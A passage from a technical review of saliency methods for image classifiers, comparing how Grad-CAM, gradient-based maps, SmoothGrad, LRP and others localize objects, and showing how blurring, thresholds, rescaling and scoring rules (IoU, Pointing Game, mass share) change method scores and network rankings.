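*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the experiment to seven networks and to every depth. Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient improved steadily from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, whereas Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the end. Five of the seven networks have global average pooling straight after that layer, so the agreement between methods there again follows mostly from the arithmetic. The other two, both VGG networks,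 are the real test of whether methods agree when applied at the same layer.

In the follow-up, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation localized well even at the pixels. The method passes the logit backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. This version passes on only positive contributions in most of the convolutional layers. According to Rao and colleagues, this preserves the signs from the last layer all the way down, so the pixel map keeps that layer's good localization. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, localization at the pixels was poor.

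A method can therefore localize well at the pixel level, but this version gets its high scores by ignoring evidence against the class. Its highlighting also depends on how the network is written, since inserting a specially designed layer can leave the network's output unchanged but move nearly all of the highlighting to regions that cannot affect that output.

### Blurring a pixel map

If noise spoils the pixel maps, blurring them should help. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The kernel's standard deviation was a quarter of its width. On VGG11, pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps blurred with a 257-pixel kernel scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

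They also checked whether the methods succeeded and failed on the same images by computing the Spearman rank correlation between each pixel-level method's localization scores and Grad-CAM's. The correlation is 1 if both methods rank the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Kernel width in pixels | Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | Input-times-gradient, VGG11 | Input-times-gradient, ResNet18 |
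|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 33 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 65 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The correlation for Integrated Gradients peaks with a 129-pixel kernel. This kernel has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which matches the width of one Grad-CAM cell on ResNet18. In the follow-up, the same kernel also raised the correlation on the larger networks, from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

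These are correlations between scores, though, and two maps can put the same share of their mass in a quarter of the grid while highlighting different things inside it. The grid also penalizes blurring only lightly, because its quarters are 224 pixels wide. A wide blur rarely moves much of the map across a border, but it would spread far beyond the outline of a small object.

Rao and colleagues think blurring works because positive and negative values cancel. In a ReLU network, the input-times-gradient values add up to the logit, apart from constants. Averaging them over a neighbourhood should therefore approximate what the neighbourhood contributed. In a grid containing a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map was strong around both animals, but after blurring only the dog had positive values.

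This may also explain why input-times-gradient gained so little on ResNet18. That network uses batch normalization, which centres each feature's values around zero before they reach the next layer. A contribution is a value times a weight, so shifting the value can flip the contribution's sign. Rao and colleagues argue that the signs become close to random, and that the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class moves into the layer's constants, which input-times-gradient leaves out. They tested this on a VGG11 with batch normalization, and wider kernels again gave no systematic improvement.

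Vanilla Gradients can't benefit from cancellation in the same way because its finished map contains only absolute values, so blurring the map only spreads the specks out. It therefore matters whether blurring comes before or after taking absolute values. Muzellec and colleagues found that removing fine detail from the gradient itself improved their scores more than removing it from the finished maps.

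### A second dog that cannot affect the output

Grad-CAM has one failure that neither resolution nor noise can explain. To isolate it, Rao and colleagues gave each quarter of the grid its own classifier. They passed the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and connected each classifier only to the feature maps from its own quarter. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right. If both show dogs, the top-left classifier's dog logit depends only on the top-left dog, so any highlighting of the other dog is wrong.

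The gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on this test at every layer. This is expected because a derivative is zero wherever a change has no effect. The small errors at later layers came from enlarging the maps, which blends values across the borders. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer highlighted both dogs.

This happens because it averages the derivatives within each feature map. The derivatives of the top-left logit are zero outside the top-left quarter, but the average weights both dogs equally. If the feature maps respond equally to both dogs and to nothing else, the localization score is 0.5.

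Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide further evidence that the difference comes from the formula. They compared eight CAM methods at the same layer of their network that could not use the bottom of the image. All except HiResCAM put between 18.5% and 55.8% of the map's magnitude in that unused region.

How much this matters depends on the network. An ordinary ResNet18 has one classifier that averages over all locations, so a second dog adds to the dog logit and Grad-CAM correctly marks it. The separate classifiers in the test make the error possible. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is artificial. They also tried a milder version in which features near a border could still include information from the neighbouring photograph. The results were very similar, but that version also had separate classifiers. The test is more realistic for networks like VGG, whose fully connected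 layers can treat locations differently without modification.

### Comparing maps at the same resolution

The grids use a measure of the whole map, whereas the Pointing Game uses only the highest point, so a single noisy pixel can decide its result. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested how much of the gap between methods disappears when all maps have the same resolution. It used 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, and the networks included a ResNet-50.

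Besides Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM in their usual forms, the comparison included SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(I) = (1/N) · Σ over n of M(I + noise_n)

Here M is the gradient map and N was 50. The noise had a standard deviation of 15% of the image's range of values.

In the earlier example of a slow wave with a tiny ripple, 10·sin(x) + 0.1·sin(200x), averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the slope of a wave of frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). For σ = 0.02, the slow wave keeps almost all of its slope of 10, while the ripple's slope falls from 20 to less than 0.01. SmoothGrad still computes gradients at the pixels rather than at the feature maps, but it measures average sensitivity around the image instead of sensitivity at the image itself.

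One reason for the test was that a coarse map can have an unfair advantage. The evaluation counted a hit if any pixel with the map's highest value lay on the object. KernelSHAP, which hides groups of pixels and measures how the output changes, gives every pixel in a group the same value. Its top group on ResNet-50 typically had about 1,000 pixels, and it scored 0.965. When one pixel was drawn at random from those with the highest value, the score fell to 0.825. The same change lowered Grad-CAM's score only from 0.873 to 0.862, because interpolation usually leaves its map with a single highest pixel.

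The researchers then averaged every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels and played the Pointing Game again. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| | Full-size map | 16-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.919 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.959 |

Resolution by itself explains very little of the gap. Vanilla Gradients improved by 0.074 with larger cells, but Grad-CAM improved by 0.086, so the distance between them grew slightly, from 0.317 to 0.329. Noise explains much more. SmoothGrad closed 74% of the gap on the full-size maps and 88% with the larger cells. (On VGG-16, the larger cells left SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM almost level, at 0.915 and 0.920.)

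With the larger cells, Vanilla Gradients missed the object in 209 of 565 photographs, SmoothGrad in 46 and Grad-CAM in 23. SmoothGrad's score came close to Grad-CAM's, but SmoothGrad still made twice as many errors.

Larger cells probably improve scores partly because they make the target easier to hit. Some of the methods tested on a vision transformer already produced maps of 16-pixel cells, and their scores didn't change. This suggests that a cell counted as a hit if any part of it touched the object, which would also explain why Grad-CAM improved even though its map was already coarse.

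The match in resolution is also incomplete, since Grad-CAM's own cells on this network are 32 pixels wide. The researchers averaged the finished maps, after taking absolute values, so the positive and negative derivatives in Vanilla Gradients could not cancel. Smoothing the gradient first might have helped that method more. SmoothGrad had a small advantage because the researchers chose its noise level from three options using localization scores on 50 other photographs, while the other two methods had no settings to tune.

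Combining the two kinds of smoothing also seems to help on Muzellec and colleagues' faithfulness test, which uses no annotations. On a ResNet50, SmoothGrad scored 0.23, and removing its high frequencies raised this to 0.37, above Grad-CAM's 0.31.

SmoothGrad does so well in the Pointing Game without using feature maps, though good localization on the grids required them, probably because the two tests measure different things. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map can score a hit by peaking on that object even if it would look the same for any other class. In a grid, such a map would spread its mass over all four photographs and score about 0.25. Averaging over noisy copies makes a gradient map steadier, but it doesn't add information about which features were present and whether they counted for or against the class. The difference this information makes comes from the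 formula, and a Pointing Game on photographs of single objects can mostly miss it.

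## How do scaling and thresholds turn different maps into different scores?

To compute an IoU, researchers must first turn the saliency map into a salient region. They combine the colour channels into one value per pixel, rescale the values and discard pixels below a threshold. Each step can change the score even if the model and the saliency method stay the same.

Vanilla Gradients gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the way they are combined can change how pixels rank. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, whereas Bang and colleagues add up the channels. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, and another has 0.5 for all three colours. The first pixel ranks higher by largest absolute value (0.7 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher by the sum of absolute values (1.5 against 1.0). Grad-CAM has only one value per cell,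 so this choice doesn't arise.

There are two common ways to rescale a map. Max rescaling divides every value by the highest one. Min-max rescaling first subtracts the lowest value, so the result always runs from 0 to 1. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map whose values run from −0.1 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, max rescaling keeps original values of at least 0.08, while min-max rescaling keeps those of at least 0. If one spot in that map fell to −2, min-max rescaling would keep everything above −1.52, which is the whole image except that spot.

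Kim and colleagues found that such low outliers were not rare in class activation maps. Grad-CAM mostly avoids the problem because it replaces negative totals with zero before rescaling.

### Bang and colleagues' two threshold rules

Bang and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the map's mean for Vanilla Gradients and at a fixed value of 0.5 for Grad-CAM.

One study found Vanilla Gradients too noisy for a single fixed threshold. A threshold at the mean left broad, unfocused regions, and one at two standard deviations above the mean left regions that were sometimes too small to score properly. For Grad-CAM, the study used a threshold of 0.5, chosen after the average value of the maps turned out to range from nearly 0 to almost 1 across models. This threshold gave consistent and balanced results when checked with different annotations and map sizes.

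Comparing their Vanilla Gradients scores with their Grad-CAM scores therefore means comparing two threshold rules as well as two saliency methods. The rules behave quite differently:

- **One standard deviation above the mean.** This rule can never keep more than half of the image, whatever the map looks like. If the values follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and few large ones, it keeps 13.5%. Rescaling doesn't affect it, because the mean and the standard deviation change along with the map.
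- **A fixed 0.5.** This rule has no such limit. If a map's values lie between 0 and 1 and average m, the salient region covers at most 2m of the image and at least 2m − 1. An average of 0.1 means at most 20% of the image, and an average of 0.9 means at least 80%.

Because the averages vary so widely, the fixed threshold must have given some models far larger salient regions than others. This is a reason to be wary of the threshold, since the size of the region affects IoU.

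### Scoring the eight-pixel maps

The eight-pixel toy network shows how large a gap in scores the maps alone can cause. Suppose people had marked pixels 1 and 2 as the object.

| | Vanilla Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Values of pixels 1 to 8 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| Threshold at mean plus one standard deviation | 2.72 | 0.70 |
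| Threshold at half the maximum | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Salient pixels under either rule | 1, 3, 7 | 1, 2 |
| IoU | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/2 = 1 |

Swapping the rules changes neither salient region, so the whole gap between 0.25 and 1 comes from the maps.

Other thresholds change the result. At 30% of the maximum, Vanilla Gradients keeps six pixels and its IoU rises to 0.33. At 10%, Grad-CAM keeps four pixels and its IoU falls to 0.5. At two standard deviations above the mean, both salient regions are empty, so the gap between their scores disappears.

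Results on real images also suggest that the threshold rule isn't the only cause. When Boggust and colleagues applied the same set of rules to several saliency methods, connected regions still often scored better than sparse ones.

### How area limits IoU

One reason for this advantage is the size of the salient region. Suppose it covers a share s of the image and the annotation covers a larger share g. The overlap can't exceed s, so the highest possible IoU is s/g, which requires every salient pixel to lie inside the annotation. If the salient pixels fell at random, the overlap would be about s × g, so the IoU expected by chance is about

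sg / (s + g − sg)

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that one object takes up 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet category, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. The table uses 35.8% as a typical value for g and, for comparison, a box that covers half the image. The salient shares are made up for illustration.

| Salient share s | Annotation share g | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected by chance |
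|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

If the box covers half the image, a map whose small salient region lies entirely on the object has an IoU of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.23 for pixels scattered at random over 30% of the image. A low IoU under Vanilla Gradients may therefore mean only that the salient region is small.

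Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet classifiers, which reached an IoU of about 0.2 under Vanilla Gradients and 0.6 under Grad-CAM. A difference in the area of the salient regions could produce a gap this large, but confirming that it did would require measuring those regions.

Box sizes also vary widely around the 35.8% average. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), the square root of box area in the ImageNet challenge is roughly uniformly distributed. In that case, half of the boxes would cover less than 25% of the image, and 29% would cover more than half of it. Many images also contain several objects of the same class (1.61 on average), so an annotation that includes all of their boxes covers more area than a single box. *SUNY* (2023) avoids this by scoring only correctly classified images that have a single box.

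Larger boxes are also easier to match by luck. The ImageNet challenge paper tested using the box from one image as the guess for another image of the same class. In the average category, the two boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 in 20.8% of cases, but for ping-pong balls the figure was below 0.2%. Across categories, the correlation between this chance accuracy and object size was 0.9.

Area also affects scores on real maps, as with the smile classifier whose Grad-CAM maps usually peaked on the mouth. Nearly all of those peaks also lay on the skin of the face, but the IoU was lower for the skin (0.13) than for the mouth (0.31), probably because the salient region covered only a small part of the skin.

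Large annotations can also favour unfocused maps. With Vanilla Gradients, a small network with 63% accuracy on ImageNet had a mean IoU of 0.13, while a much larger one with 85% accuracy had 0.07. Bang and colleagues noticed that the small network's maps were less focused, and suspect it scored higher because ImageNet annotations tend to cover large regions.

Keeping as many salient pixels as the annotation contains removes the difference in area. Then s equals g, and a perfect score is always possible. Boggust and colleagues tried this rule, along with rules that keep a fixed percentage of pixels. They warn that a fixed percentage produces low IoU for images with large annotations, and they prefer thresholds based on the map's values when annotation sizes vary a lot. That advice makes sense for comparing images under one saliency method, but matching the areas seems fairer to me in principle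 for comparing two methods, because the score then depends only on where each map's highest values are.

### What a fixed threshold did to another field

Weakly supervised object localization has had the same problem for years. Researchers train a classifier on class labels alone, keep the part of its saliency map above a threshold, and draw a box around it to try to locate the object. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a threshold of 20% of the map's maximum. For a bell-shaped highlight, this keeps a region 2.3 times as large as a 50% threshold would.

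*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) shows how sensitive the boxes are to the threshold. On a radar image, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a good box, 30% included too much background, and a higher threshold cut off part of the object. The best of three thresholds also differed from image to image.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argued that part of the field's apparent progress came from inconsistent thresholds. Some earlier papers used 0.2, one used 0.15 and another searched a grid of values. Many newer training techniques spread the map over more of the object, which can produce a better box at a fixed threshold. But lowering the threshold for an older, more concentrated map can produce a similar box.

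In the extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe and colleagues scored each method at its own best threshold and gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning. The best thresholds differed widely between datasets and networks. On ImageNet, none of the six newer methods beat plain class activation mapping by more than 0.2 percentage points on average, and on the other two datasets none beat it. Thresholds explain only part of the difference from earlier results, because Choe and colleagues also standardized the training and stopped counting classification errors as localization errors.

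Rescaling affects scores even with the best threshold. Kim and colleagues applied class activation mapping to classifiers with ordinary training and to classifiers trained on images with randomly hidden patches, and tested both on photographs of birds. The scores are the percentage of boxes that matched the annotation, averaged over three networks and three levels of strictness, with the best threshold in each case.

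| Rescaling | Ordinary training | Training with hidden patches |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Max | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| Min-max, with the 90th percentile as the maximum | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| Min-max, with a low percentile as the minimum | 64.3 | 67.9 |

Ordinary training wins under two of the rescalings and loses under the other two, although the saliency method is the same throughout.

Box accuracy involves a second threshold, the IoU at which a box counts as correct. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that if this threshold is 50%, a box with an IoU of 49.9% scores zero, just like one with an IoU of 1%. On the bird photographs, the paper contrasts a box accuracy of 98.45% with an IoU of 73.12%.

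### Scores without a threshold

Rescaling a saliency map doesn't affect its Pointing Game result as long as the pixels keep the same ranking by value, but the game's hits and misses can be misleading. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows a map for "horse" that counts as a miss because its highest point lies just outside the horse, although 64.6% of the map's mass is on the animal or right next to it. A map for "person" counts as a hit with only 14.7% of its mass on or right next to the person.

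Ties can also affect the score. In the eight-pixel example, pixels 1, 3 and 7 share the highest value under Vanilla Gradients, and only pixel 1 is inside the annotation. The map scores a hit if the program accepts any of the tied pixels or picks the first one, but a random pick has only a one-in-three chance. Grad-CAM scores a hit under all three rules because both of its highest pixels are inside the annotation.

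Raatikainen and Rahtu propose using the mass share instead, with a slightly widened outline of the object as the annotation. They compared the two scores on COCO photographs. On a ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 38.0% in the Pointing Game, and Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, scored 25.9%. Their mass shares were 30.5% and 24.5%, so the gap was about half as large.

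For objects that filled less than 10% of the image, Grad-CAM's mass share fell to 11.9%. Faint background values that a threshold would remove also lower the mass share. If a dog fills a quarter of the image, and the map is 1 everywhere on the dog and 0.2 everywhere on the lawn around it, the mass share is 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.5, the IoU is 1.

Another option is to try every threshold. Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images, compute saliency coverage and ground truth coverage at each threshold, and take the area under the resulting curve. In the eight-pixel example, this area is 0.33 for Vanilla Gradients, 1 for Grad-CAM and 0.25 for a uniform map.

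They used this score to compare saliency methods on photographs from Open Images, averaging over three networks. Vanilla Gradients scored 54.8 after heavy blurring, class activation mapping scored 60.5, and a map that peaked at the centre of the image scored 46.7. The networks all ended in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM would differ from class activation mapping only in its treatment of negative values. These results are good evidence that a gap between the methods remains without a fixed threshold. SmoothGrad scored lower than Vanilla Gradients on all three networks, even though it came close to Grad-CAM in the Pointing Game.

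Rescaling the maps affects the score because the same threshold applies to every image. Kim and colleagues' scores for class activation mapping ranged from 57.2 to 61.4 on the same photographs, depending on how the maps were rescaled.

### Comparing maps with graded human attention

All of these scores treat every annotated pixel as equally important. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes measures from eye-movement research that instead compare two maps as continuous distributions. Mohseni, Block and Ragan built a benchmark for this kind of comparison in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021).

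Ten people per image drew around the areas they thought best represented the object. The researchers overlaid the drawings to make a graded map, with higher values where more people agreed, then removed anything outside the object's exact outline. The benchmark covers 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC, 100 from ImageNet, and 400 text documents.

The score is 1 minus the mean absolute error between the saliency map and the human map, after both are rescaled. It needs no threshold, but area affects it too. With pixels 1 and 2 as the annotation, the eight-pixel maps score 0.58 for Vanilla Gradients and 0.97 for Grad-CAM. A completely blank map scores 0.75, because it matches the annotation on the six pixels outside the object. A sparse map can therefore score well on a small object without highlighting any of it.

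Mohseni and colleagues tested the benchmark with Grad-CAM maps from a VGG-19 network for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Scores based on the graded maps and those based on plain outlines had a correlation of 0.896. The two sets of scores were not interchangeable, however, partly because people tended to select the animals' faces, while an outline gives every part of the animal the same weight.

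The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the Grad-CAM maps explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the graded maps and at 0.268 with those from the outlines. The graded-map scores were closer to people's judgement, but neither score predicted it well.

The human ratings were also biased. People were more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that highlighted the background. They also rated LIME, which scores whole patches of similar pixels, lower than Grad-CAM, and the benchmark scores didn't explain the difference. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that the look of the maps influenced the ratings, since LIME's are blocky and Grad-CAM's are smooth.

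## How much do scores and model rankings change with the method?

Changing the saliency method can triple a network's alignment score. If every network's score tripled, the ranking would stay the same, so the change wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to compare networks. The ranking changes when a new method raises some networks' scores much more than others'.

### 195 ImageNet classifiers

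Bang and colleagues scored 195 classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The models had between about 1 million and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. The annotations were the bounding boxes of ImageNet's validation images. Bang and colleagues applied Vanilla Gradients to all 195 models and Grad-CAM to the 150 that contain convolutional layers.

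The models' average IoU ranged from about 0 to 0.2 under Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 under Grad-CAM. An IoU of 0.2 would therefore be at the top of the range for Vanilla Gradients but near the bottom for Grad-CAM. A difference of 0.05 between two models is also hard to interpret on its own, because it is a quarter of the Vanilla Gradients range but a tenth of the Grad-CAM range.

These ranges don't reveal whether the ranking changed. Suppose each model's Grad-CAM score were

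0.1 + 2.5 × (its Vanilla Gradients score)

Scores from 0 to 0.2 would become scores from 0.1 to 0.6, and every model would keep its rank. But the formula

0.6 − 2.5 × (its Vanilla Gradients score)

produces the same range and turns the ranking upside down. To tell these cases apart, one would need the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, and Bang and colleagues don't report it.

The ranges also cover different sets of models, because the 45 models without convolutional layers have no Grad-CAM scores. Transformers generally scored lower than convolutional networks, so some of the lowest scores under Vanilla Gradients may belong to models missing from the Grad-CAM range. The two threshold rules also differed.

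Bang and colleagues found that ranking models by two alignment scores, IoU and the Pointing Game, gave similar results, with a Spearman correlation of 0.902. They call the two scores interchangeable for comparing models, which is reasonable for broad trends but risky for choosing between two particular models. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.902 would still mean that the two scores ranked about one pair of models in seven in opposite orders.

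CaiT-S24, a transformer, and ResNeSt-269e, a convolutional network, both had an accuracy of 85%. Under Vanilla Gradients, ResNeSt had the higher IoU (0.07 against 0.05), but CaiT had the higher Pointing Game score (0.51 against 0.45).

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ a lot under a single saliency method. Three convolutional networks with accuracies of 81 or 82% had these average scores, which are too high to come from Vanilla Gradients and so must come from Grad-CAM:

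| | IoU | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | 0.57 | 0.89 |

ConvNeXt is clearly last on both scores. The two RegNets have very different IoU scores but almost the same Pointing Game score, so the size of a difference between models depends on the score used.

The ranges justify Bang and colleagues' advice to use a single saliency method in a comparison. Testing whether the choice of method also affects which model ranks first requires scores for the same models under several methods.

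### Four networks under two methods

Morrison, Mehra and Perer ran a small experiment of this kind in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*. They noted that earlier studies had usually tested one network with several saliency methods, or several networks with one method. Neither design can show whether changing the saliency method reverses the ranking of two networks.

The models were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B6, and two transformers, Swin and CaiT, in versions chosen to have comparable accuracy and parameter counts. The test images were the 100 ImageNet photographs in Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, five from each of 20 classes, and the annotations were the benchmark's human attention maps.

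The two saliency methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI computes Integrated Gradients for the pixels, divides the image into segments, and ranks the segments by the importance of the pixels inside them. Its maps therefore consist of regions, like Grad-CAM's, but they are based on gradients at the pixels.

The average IoU of each network was:

| | XRAI | Grad-CAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.221 | 0.189 | −0.032 |
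| ResNet | 0.197 | 0.216 | +0.019 |
| CaiT | 0.082 | 0.101 | +0.019 |
| Swin | 0.079 | 0.264 | +0.185 |

Swin moves from last place to first. Only EfficientNet's score falls, and it drops from first place to third. Four of the six pairs of networks change order.

Not all of these changes are reliable. Morrison and colleagues used a test that corrects for multiple comparisons. Under XRAI, each convolutional network scored significantly higher than each transformer, but the differences within the two groups were not significant. Under Grad-CAM, all the differences were significant except those between ResNet and EfficientNet and between ResNet and Swin. EfficientNet and Swin are therefore the only pair whose order reverses with a significant difference under both methods, with EfficientNet better aligned under XRAI and Swin better aligned under Grad-CAM.

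The abstract makes a broader claim, that convolutional networks align with human perception better than transformers under XRAI but worse under Grad-CAM. But the convolutional networks' average is still higher under Grad-CAM, at 0.203 against 0.183, although their lead is only 0.020, down from 0.129 under XRAI. The transformers' average also combines very different scores, since Swin had the highest of the four networks and CaiT the lowest. The data support a reversal between two particular networks but provide little evidence about transformers in general.

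Morrison and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the images for which all four networks predicted the same class. They found the same trends and the same significant differences, so differences in the networks' predictions don't explain the result.

The size of the salient region explains only part of the change. For a single image, ground truth coverage divided by saliency coverage gives the area of the salient region relative to the annotation. Applying this to the averages is only approximate, but it suggests that Swin's salient region grew from about 43% of the annotation's area under XRAI to 68% under Grad-CAM, while EfficientNet's stayed at a little over 60%. Larger regions can reach a higher IoU, but Swin's region was also better placed under Grad-CAM, as the share of it inside the annotation doubled from 0.255 to 0.511.

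Differences between the networks' average scores account for 49% of the variation in the table's eight scores, and the difference between the two saliency methods' averages accounts for 13%. The remaining 38% comes from particular combinations of network and method, mostly those involving Swin. This last part causes the rank reversals, because without it, changing the method would shift every network's score by the same amount. A study that reported only the average effect of changing the method would miss it.

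The same dependence affects comparisons between saliency methods. Across all four networks, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.192 and XRAI 0.145, a significant difference. Morrison and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM aligns better with human perception regardless of the network. But almost all of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from Swin, since without that network the averages are 0.169 for Grad-CAM and 0.167 for XRAI.

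XRAI's developers had found that it outperformed Grad-CAM on an Inception network and a ResNet-50. In this experiment, it did better than Grad-CAM on EfficientNet but slightly worse on ResNet-101. The tests used different images and measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither test supports a general ranking of the two methods.

Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers only four networks and 100 images. They also limit their conclusion to the layers where they applied Grad-CAM, which were in the last block of each network. Which layer to use is less clear for transformers than for ordinary convolutional networks, and another layer could have given Swin or CaiT a different score.

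### VGG-16 against ResNet-50

This experiment used XRAI rather than Vanilla Gradients, so it doesn't show that the two central methods of this comparison can disagree about which network is better aligned. The tables in *Playing the Network Backward* contain a case where they do. The paper compares saliency methods but never compares the networks, so the reversal described here is this report's reading of its tables, not a finding of the paper.

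All the scores come from the same 565 photographs with object outlines. They include the Pointing Game and the shares of the map's mass and of its 1,000 highest-valued pixels that lie inside the outline.

| | VGG-16, Vanilla Gradients | ResNet-50, Vanilla Gradients | VGG-16, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.830 | 0.873 |
| Mass share | 0.522 | 0.481 | 0.557 | 0.664 |
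| Highest 1,000 pixels | 0.688 | 0.568 | 0.821 | 0.850 |

VGG-16 is ahead of ResNet-50 on all three scores under Vanilla Gradients but behind on all three under Grad-CAM. The Pointing Game counts the photographs in which the saliency map's highest point lies on the object. VGG-16 led by 103 photographs under Vanilla Gradients, and ResNet-50 led by 24 under Grad-CAM.

The first of these differences is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.701 to 0.773 for VGG-16 and from 0.515 to 0.596 for ResNet-50. Under Grad-CAM, the intervals overlap slightly, running from 0.798 to 0.860 for VGG-16 and from 0.844 to 0.899 for ResNet-50.

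Overlapping intervals don't prove that a difference is due to chance, because the interval for the difference itself can still exclude zero. If the two sets of results were independent, the interval for ResNet-50's advantage under Grad-CAM would run from about 0.001 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero. Both networks were tested on the same photographs, so a paired test would be more appropriate. It would probably also be more precise, since some photographs are hard for both networks, but it requires the results for each photograph. The Pointing Game results alone are therefore only moderate evidence of a reversal.

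The mass share is stronger evidence that the ranking changes with the method. ResNet-50 leads by 0.107 under Grad-CAM, where the intervals are far apart, and VGG-16 leads by 0.041 under Vanilla Gradients. The Vanilla Gradients intervals touch, but by the same calculation the interval for the difference runs from about 0.011 to 0.071. Both leads are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. For the highest 1,000 pixels, ResNet-50's lead under Grad-CAM is too small to rule out chance.

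We can't tell from one reversal between two networks how common reversals are. The networks also differ in ways that directly affect the maps, such as the layers after their last feature maps. The ranking could therefore have changed because of how well each method works on each architecture, rather than because of anything the networks learned about objects.

### The same networks under eleven methods

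The paper also reports results for the same networks with nine other established methods, and for most of these methods with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. These results help show whether Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM are an unusual pair.

Three of the methods need a short introduction. DeepLIFT compares each unit's response to the image with its response to a reference input and passes the difference backwards. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently, and LayerCAM uses a separate weight for each location. The table also has two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP-γ gives positive contributions extra weight, and LRP-ε damps the influence of units with weak evidence. These are the Pointing Game scores:

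| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.513 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.701 | 0.727 | not tested |
| LRP-ε | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| LRP-γ | 0.692 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.873 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.823 | 0.834 | not tested |
| LayerCAM | 0.720 | 0.869 | not tested |
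| LIME | 0.972 | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.961 |

ResNet-50's score ranges from 0.556 to 0.965 depending on the saliency method. Under any single method, its score differs from VGG-16's by at most 0.182. So for these two networks, the choice of method can change a score by more than twice as much as the choice of network.

VGG-16 scores higher under four methods and ResNet-50 under seven. Some of these differences are tiny, such as 0.782 against 0.789 for SmoothGrad, and shouldn't count as a win for either network. Others are large, but they don't all favor the same network. VGG-16 scores higher under LIME and ResNet-50 under LayerCAM, with clearly separate confidence intervals in both cases. Noise in Vanilla Gradients therefore can't explain all of the disagreement.

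Methods in the same family can also give different results. Integrated Gradients and Vanilla Gradients both rank VGG-16 higher, but SmoothGrad shows almost no difference. The two versions of LRP give conflicting results, so a researcher who reported that "relevance propagation" favours one of these networks would need to specify the version.

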